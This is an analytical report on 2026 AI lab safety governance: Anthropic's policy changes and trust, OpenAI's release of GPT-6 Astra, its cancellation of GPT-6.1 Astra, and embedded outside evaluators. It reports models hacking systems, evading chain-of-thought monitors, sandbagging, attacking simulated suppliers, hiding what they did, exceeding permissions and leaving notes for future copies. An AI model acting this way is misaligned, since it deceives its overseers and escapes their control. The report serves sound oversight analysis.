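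Anthropic changed its policy openly, gave reasons, and followed a procedure that allowed changes, but it had also benefited for more than two years from a widespread belief that it had bound itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of the piece then asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

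No current employee appears to have publicly opposed the change. Staff who disagree with a decision now have more information but fewer rules to cite. The February policy promised them unredacted risk reports. By July, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees would get those reports and others with ordinary clearance a lightly redacted version. Staff can report a breach of the policy to more than one person, and since early 2026 they have been able to ask informally whether something is a breach. But someone who thinks Anthropic should pause because its safeguards are behind usually can't claim that a decision to continue breaches the policy.

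Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it said in April, and its July text adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. Its pause on the general release of new advanced models in November suggests that it meant this. But the decision is now up to its leaders, and a future chief executive could decide differently without breaking any promise.

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organizers counted more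 than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they presumably objected for different reasons. The statement is better evidence about Anthropic's reputation than about its testing, since its main complaint would stand even if every test had been excellent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a different case that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposed a general pause but wanted a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. This fits the February reasoning that limits should bind everyone, but it does not explain what should restrain Anthropic until such a law exists.

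### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust has done

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of Anthropic's board, could act as a restraint, but its known part in release decisions is small. For Opus 4, it received the report on the model's abilities, and Anthropic lists it among those who oversaw the process. There appears to be no public record of the trust objecting to, delaying or voting on a release. It may have raised concerns privately, but unlike OpenAI's safety committee, whose chair testified about two delays, it has not had to describe its work in court.

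The trust's formal role has changed more than once. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to tell the trust about a release decision "before moving forward", so it had a chance to object. The February 2026 version requires the two executives to share their decision promptly after they approve a risk report. The trust might therefore learn of a disagreement only after they have decided.

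In return, the trust gained a veto in one situation. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models would pose that risk anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This reasoning about competitors is the argument most likely to mislead a careful company. But the executives judge whether the overall risk is high and how much their case depends on competitors. If they conclude that the risk is low, as they did for automated research in February, they do not need the trust's approval.

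In April 2026, Anthropic promised the trust regular briefings and gave it the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This review power could be the trust's most useful one. If the trust had held it in February, it could have asked METR to examine the staff survey, including the answers that changed. It is not publicly known whether the trust has requested a review.

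By November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. No public document appears to show that this has changed the trust's powers over releases, and the July policy keeps the powers the trust gained in April. The board can amend that policy after consulting the trust, but doesn't need its consent. The trust's stronger protection is its power to appoint directors. That power comes from Anthropic's corporate documents, not its safety policy, so new shareholders could weaken the trust only if those documents allow it.

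## OpenAI's Astra models: one released with new safeguards, one cancelled

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI reorganized the staff who assess its models for catastrophic risks. Over the next two months, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, and then cancelled the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. The cancellation appears to be the only publicly known case of OpenAI giving up a planned release because of how a model behaved in tests.

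### What happened to the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the report in The Next Web. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and for hacking. Nobody seemed to have lost their job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

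OpenAI disputed this on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and conceded it should have asked for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

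The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ over whether specialists who work in separate teams and answer to the same executive still count as a team. For a tester with a doubt, the label matters less than whom they have to go through to raise it. In 2024 the preparedness team bargained with OpenAI's leaders as a group and got them to agree on a fallback model in case GPT-4o failed its tests. Neither account makes clear whether a biology specialist inside a larger team would now have to persuade that team's manager before reaching Jain, or could reach her sooner than before.

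In the original article, Constantin complained that no single team had a complete overview any longer. According to OpenAI, Jain has that overview, which means the company relies heavily on one person. The assessments evidently continued, because about a week after the reported change they led to the most serious finding OpenAI had yet made under its framework.

### The first training pause

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests in July. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, blamed this and similar incidents at Anthropic on the companies "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well".

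In the first week of August, OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to let government agencies and some AI safety organizations test the model.

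On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

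OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face break-in to make its training systems more secure. Both statements can be true if the break-in prompted the pause and worry about Astra raised the standard for resuming training.

OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing cost of that work. Before July, it had mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. The company moved safety research into the new, more secure systems before other work, so the people studying Astra's behavior should have lost less time to the pause than those making it more capable.

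OpenAI's pause may not have been as complete as its own rules required. As Fortune noted, the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI instead continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It did not formally rate Astra Critical until September 1, and by then it had specified the safeguards, so on paper it never had a Critical model without them. A strict reader could object that OpenAI should have stopped all development on August 7, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy, OpenAI's framework did not require the company to treat such doubt as if the model had crossed the threshold, although OpenAI did tighten security right away.

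Other companies did not join the pause. Anthropic held that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had stopped testing its own models on hacking problems after disclosing three break-ins in late July, so its approach differed less from OpenAI's than it seemed.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

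A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a standard test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found and exploited unknown flaws in both. An outside firm, Irregular, found a similar jump. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems based on real systems, while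 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI's hacking tests gave mostly consistent results, unlike the biology tests Anthropic had struggled with, and the company's announcements show no sign that anyone disputed the rating. The harder question was whether the safeguards were good enough to release such a model at all.

### The evidence for releasing it

On September 1, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard in its framework. OpenAI had to show this for two dangers, that a criminal might use Astra to attack someone and that Astra might attack someone without being asked, as other OpenAI models had in July.

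Against criminals, the main figure was a refusal rate. Testers tried prompts designed to get around the model's refusals, known as jailbreaks, and Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

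1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

For Sol it would be over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the calculation leaves out OpenAI's other defenses. Separate programs look for misuse, the model behaves more strictly for accounts that seem risky, and staff can investigate and shut down abuse. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

The comparison with Sol may also overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the fixed jailbreak prompts used in the comparison had been designed to defeat earlier models, so those models did worse on them. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program it had kept out of training.

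The evidence about Astra's own conduct looked even better. OpenAI built a test based on what had gone wrong in July. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking problems and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal to let it take an action. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from inside the company, monitors flagged serious misbehavior by Astra about half as often as by Sol.

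By the rule of three, a kind of misbehavior that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) from tests on "mundane" tasks. The objection has some merit, because dangerous situations are likely to be unusual.

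OpenAI moved partway toward this view after the launch. On September 9 it revised the system card to explain which tests it had built after training and how the test based on the July incident related to that training. It also added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It would have been better to include this warning at launch, because readers had already had six days to form an impression of the results.

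OpenAI did disclose one important way in which Astra was worse than Sol. Companies often watch for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to write incriminating things in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI qualified this finding by noting that Astra had been instructed to do this, and that in other tests it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules.

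This matters because monitoring was one of OpenAI's main reasons for thinking the release was safe. The company had extended it to all outside use of Astra with tools, and the monitoring system could stop a task on its own. OpenAI was relying on monitoring that had become somewhat weaker, and it argued that the model's good behavior made this tolerable. That could well be correct, but if the model behaved worse than the tests suggested, the monitors would also be less likely to reveal it.

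OpenAI also reduced the risk by reserving the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It warned everyone else that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work. On September 1 it declined to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It launched the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organizations got access first and that paying customers were to follow within days.

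OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement that it might be Critical. On September 1 the company was still running a new round of red-teaming, although it had already stated its conclusion about the safeguards. By September 3 it listed new rounds of automated red-teaming as done. A bad result in those two days could presumably still have stopped the launch, but OpenAI would then have had to withdraw a public statement that the model was safe enough.

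### What the UK's testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also tested Astra before its release, to see whether it would carry out unauthorized attacks while taking a hacking test. AISI found that Astra did this more often than either Sol or the older GPT-5.5. It published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) on September 28, 25 days after the launch.

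Astra attacked software suppliers in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). AISI used language models to simulate everything in these tests, so no real system was at risk. It also turned off the programs that are supposed to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

| What the testers measured | Who ran the test | Astra compared with Sol |
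|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests for forbidden hacking help | OpenAI | Better: 91.5% against 59% |
| Attacking surrounding systems instead of solving the problem | OpenAI | Better: never, against 56% |
| Serious misbehavior in simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | Better: about half as many flags |
| How well monitors can follow its reasoning | OpenAI | Worse |
| Unauthorized attacks on simulated software suppliers | AISI | Worse |

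OpenAI and AISI both put Astra in a hacking exercise without its usual safeguards. It never misbehaved in OpenAI's test but did so more than a quarter of the time in AISI's. The tests offered different opportunities to misbehave, and Astra may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning the general rule. It may also have treated AISI's environment as a simulation and the attack as part of the exercise. In that case, the result would overstate the danger, though a model that attacks whenever it treats its environment as simulated would still be dangerous if it mistook a real system for a simulation.

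AISI's result shows that OpenAI's claim was too broad. The company had written that Astra was "far more likely" than Sol to stay within its authorized scope, but in at least one setting Astra was less likely to do so. Neither of the figures above predicts how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

By the time AISI published this, OpenAI had paused training again. It had disclosed cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions, including visiting government websites without permission, and said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1 and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. The pause covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models.

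On the evening of September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the report. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and might have announced it at its annual developer conference on September 29.

News organizations described the decision differently. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, called it a delay. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an AFP story, reported that OpenAI "will not release" the model. AFP's description has proved more accurate, because OpenAI's next Astra model was GPT-6.2.

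Saachi Jain explained the decision in interviews, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest about its own actions, showing "higher levels of deception" by trying to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also used outside tools and services and did things beyond its assignment without asking permission. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that these findings came from two separate evaluations.

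GPT-6.1 Astra was also more persistent in finishing tasks and was supposed to be much better at working without human help. These improvements may be closely related to the problem. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to update a shared spreadsheet that turns out to be locked. An agent that gives up easily will report that the file is locked, while a more persistent one will look for another way in, perhaps through a colleague's account that happens to be open. Both are trying to do what the person asked, but training that rewards finished tasks will favor the more persistent agent unless something penalizes its method.

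The loss of honesty makes this much worse. If the agent reports that it used the colleague's account, the person can object and change the instructions, but if it reports only that the spreadsheet is up to date, nobody learns that anything went wrong until the colleague notices. A model that is somewhat more deceptive and somewhat more willing to exceed its authority could therefore be considerably more dangerous than either change alone would suggest.

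Testing whether a model is worse than its predecessor is attractive to a company because nobody has to decide how much deception is acceptable. But the test's usefulness depends on how safe the predecessor was. AISI's simulations suggest that GPT-6 Astra was more prone than Sol to attack without authorization, so a GPT-6.1 that merely matched Astra would have passed Jain's comparison without being especially safe.

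### Who raised the concerns and who decided

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI researchers raised the concerns that led to the decision. Gangwar's summary gives the same account and adds that they raised them during internal testing. Neither account names the researchers, says how many there were, or describes what they asked for. They may have urged the company to cancel the model, or only reported two bad scores and left the conclusion to others.

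It is also unclear who made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, Sam Altman or someone he had designated would make it after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Jain announced the result and, according to OpenAI, led the people who assess catastrophic risks. That makes her a likely source of the recommendation, but neither the Associated Press nor Gangwar says she made the decision.

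Neither account mentions OpenAI's board or its Safety and Security Committee, so it is unclear whether the committee or management decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. If the committee did, that would be a more important act than the two delays Kolter described at the Musk trial. If management acted first and told the committee afterward, the cancellation doesn't show whether the board can stop a launch that executives want.

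They also omit the scores on the two evaluations, when someone first raised the problem, and whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway. Perhaps nobody did. In the earlier disputes at OpenAI, people who wanted more time told journalists that their managers had refused it. This time the managers sided with the objectors, so the objectors had less reason to leak and outsiders know less about what was said.

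Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI with a "seemingly unilateral decision" but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. This is a fair point even for people who trust OpenAI's present leaders, because as far as the public can tell, those leaders could also have chosen to launch the model.

### Why OpenAI cancelled it

OpenAI says it cancelled the model because the model failed its safety tests. Considerable evidence supports this explanation. The complaints were specific and concerned the behavior that mattered most for a model with this ability. Because GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI had to protect against unauthorized actions by the model as well as misuse by people, and it had told the public that the model's good behavior was the primary protection. A successor that behaved worse undermined the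 argument for releasing the whole series. OpenAI had also promised in May 2025, after the trouble with sycophancy, that deception could block a launch.

Applying the rules still required judgment, however. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so getting worse in one important way was evidently not enough to stop a release. It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because GPT-6 Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers told it to, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra apparently hid its actions while doing ordinary assigned work. But OpenAI's published framework sets no threshold for either behavior, so someone had to draw that distinction.

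Outside pressure may have influenced whoever made the decision. In August, 15 Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies, and members of Congress wanted answers. More incidents followed in September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was due at the White House with other AI executives on September 29, and announcing a model that had deceived its testers just before that meeting would have been awkward.

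The White House meeting is a weak explanation for the decision. The developer conference was on the same day, so OpenAI had to decide by September 28 whether to announce the model, regardless of the meeting. If the September pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra, the researchers probably had their bad results before September 20, more than a week earlier. The meeting better explains why OpenAI publicized the decision. The company had not yet launched the model and could have dropped it quietly, but Jain gave an interview about it.

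OpenAI was not avoiding risk in general that month, either. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, in the middle of the training pause. On September 29, the day after the cancellation, it added to the system card an appendix about Dots, its new always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. A company worried mainly about appearances would probably not have introduced agents that act on their own that week. This suggests that OpenAI disliked something specific about GPT-6.1 Astra.

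Another possibility is that OpenAI had little to lose by cancelling the model because a better one was coming. On August 28, OpenAI had restarted one of the large training runs it had held back for future versions of Astra. It hasn't been established whether that run produced GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 or neither, but OpenAI was clearly working on later versions. By December 1, AISI had published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. In hindsight, the cancellation left OpenAI without a slightly better model for perhaps a couple of months, during which it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

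In September this would have been less certain, since training had stopped and OpenAI had not yet said when it would restart. The pause may have made cancellation more attractive. Developers usually fix a model that oversteps its permissions by training it further, and an October launch left almost no time for that. If more training was needed anyway, they might as well work on the next version.

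These explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, the tests gave OpenAI a real reason to stop, and the incidents and the prospect of a successor made stopping easier. Anthropic's caution over Opus 4 had also been easier because its new safeguards were nearly ready. OpenAI's decision would be much more impressive if GPT-6.1 Astra had been its only new model for a year, or if a rival had just overtaken it. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team that October over the pace of its launches, evidently did not think one cancellation had changed the company's habits.

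Some ordinary records would help distinguish between the explanations. A dated recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group would show whether the objection came before the September pause. The scores would show whether the model failed badly or narrowly, and the training schedule would show whether OpenAI already had a promising version of GPT-6.2 when it decided.

### What the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed

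AISI's tests measured hacking ability, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra corrected the faults OpenAI cited. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new simulated company network called Zero Energy. Earlier practice networks often contained weaknesses planted for the model to find. AISI planted none in this one and had its design reviewed for security, so a model had to find a way in that the designers didn't know about.

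Both Astra models passed AISI's hacking test with their safeguards against hacking turned off. Kovacs (2026) notes in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that the test network was the most difficult AISI had built. The result supports OpenAI's decision to treat the series as Critical. It also means the test is already saturated, as Anthropic's tests of AI research were.

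If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, its honesty and respect for permission matter at least as much as GPT-6 Astra's. The most direct check would be to run it on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and publish all three models' scores side by side. A score between the other two would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI has said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the bar but has not said where the bar is.

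## What happens when outside evaluators disagree with the company

OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that ended GPT-6.1 Astra. Outside evaluators who reach an equally firm conclusion can usually only advise. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Evaluators have since gained deeper access and more freedom to publish, but no private evaluator is known to have the power to stop a launch.

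### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. In a typical test, researchers give a model a goal and put it in an invented situation where deceiving someone would help. They might tell it to keep a factory running, then let it read an email from managers who plan to replace the model. If the model disables its monitoring or lies about what it did, that counts as scheming.

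Anthropic gave Apollo an early snapshot of Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) quotes Apollo's notes describing the model trying to write self-propagating worms, fabricating legal documents and leaving hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it deceived people so often when deception was useful.

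Anthropic published Apollo's advice and its own reply in the model's system card. Anthropic had seen much the same behavior in its own tests and attributed most of it to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, a fault it had not yet corrected. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts. Anthropic worked on this fault in later versions and released Opus 4 in May 2025.

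The explanation is plausible, since a model that obeys too readily will look like a schemer if its instructions push it toward scheming. But Anthropic thought the fault explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely". Apollo could have measured the rest by running the same scenarios on the release version and comparing the rates. There appears to be no public record that it did. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of the release version, because Apollo's finding is about a version that was never released.

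Critics of OpenAI's o3 tests worried that a good result from an early checkpoint might not apply to the released model. With Opus 4, Anthropic argued that a bad result no longer applied. Both arguments can be correct, but a company has an obvious reason to find the second convincing, so having the same outsiders retest the model would have been worth a few days' delay.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice that embarrassed it. It could have waited for a clean result from a later version and reported only that.

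METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey after the company released Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended reading the original.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was among those who wanted outside evaluators to start testing during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator who receives only the model can't inspect those procedures.

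In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and publication |
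|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its own tests missed | Not specified in the terms Mowshowitz quotes |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
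| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI and its outside evaluators negotiate the scope of the evaluations. METR has the most freedom on paper, because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This promise gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too many requests.

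OpenAI chose to begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The red-teamer who thinks Linnet's biology tests used the wrong checkpoint would therefore probably find that none of the four assessors had been asked to look at those tests.

The assessors will see material that outsiders rarely see. Depending on the assessment, they can examine checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read models' raw chains of thought. It will also see documents from OpenAI's safety cases and many transcripts from earlier training and testing.

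Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an engineer OpenAI hasn't approved tells an Apollo assessor at lunch that a monitor failed, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing it in any depth. To publish the claim, Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it or independent evidence, such as the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the findings.

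This keeps Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it may reveal to OpenAI which engineer has been talking. An engineer who fears being identified and does not want to share information without permission may say nothing. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

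OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak with other employees. There is a fair case for starting with limited access, since full access would include trade secrets and perhaps information that would help an attacker. But Altman had promised something else. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. This is better evidence than any critic's complaint, because Transluce had agreed to the terms and had no reason to make them sound worse.

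OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part in the assessment, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period generally makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and the company it assessed, so that nobody softens a report in the hope of a job. Transluce's summary of its terms does not include the length of any cooling-off period.

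Such a rule would not deal with every conflict. Mowshowitz notes a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, but also thinks Goodfire's part in the program looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, since the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public may not learn much from it about whether OpenAI's tests are good enough.

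### If OpenAI rejects a finding

If Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests miss a common kind of deception, and OpenAI thinks Transluce has misread the results, Transluce can keep the conclusion in its report because it has editorial control. OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under the terms for Apollo, another outside evaluator, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce and Apollo can both disclose that redactions affected their conclusions.

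Evaluators had much weaker rights a year earlier, when they needed OpenAI's approval for anything they published. One contract excerpt that OpenAI released in 2025 also made the contract's own terms confidential, so testers bound by it could not freely explain what they had agreed not to reveal. Apollo calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency", and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI.

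If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and may also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee receives the full, unredacted findings regardless of what is published.

This last right could be the most important one in the agreement for release decisions. The committee, unlike Transluce, can delay a launch, and an unedited outside report would give it something to compare with managers' briefings.

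The committee still has to act on what it reads. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under its agreements with two states, points out that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are both on the committee, so it is probably more independent than the board as a whole.

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include Linnet before its launch. A disagreement would matter most at that stage, but if Transluce found a serious problem, it could warn only OpenAI and the committee. The public could not learn about it until Linnet was on sale. OpenAI has good reasons to keep unreleased products secret, but journalists and regulators would not know about the warning and so could not press for a delay.

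Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors, from September, also include time for OpenAI to respond and fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay is standard and sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a test was too short, because publishing that endangers nobody.

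As of early December, none of the four appears to have published a report from the program, and Transluce was only due to begin work that month. Nobody yet knows how the committee will treat an appeal.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic began giving METR similar access a month before OpenAI's announcement. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators.

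METR's published reports on Anthropic did not become more complete after the company lost its veto over them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report for METR under older terms, which let the company block publication or remove any passage. They report in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and was based on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

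The difference probably has more to do with access than with goodwill. The earlier reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. The later assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Few people worried about an AI race would want METR to publish that information.

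METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely and list much of what it had to leave out. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders who disagree with METR's interpretation cannot check it against that evidence. The more evidence an evaluator sees that the public cannot, the more the public has to trust the evaluator.

There is no sign that METR can delay a release at Anthropic. Its influence depends on persuading the company's leaders or publishing something that makes them reconsider.

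Less is known about Google DeepMind. METR lists it among five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Google does not appear to have published terms for embedded evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used an older approach, in which companies shared their most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically, independent of particular launches, so it was not meant to settle whether a given model was ready.

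### Governments and auditors

Government testers do not depend on AI companies for income, but they usually still need their cooperation. OpenAI told the OECD that tests with the American and British institutes inform its review of new models. Britain's AI Security Institute cannot block a release, but it can warn a company privately or publish its results, as it did after the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

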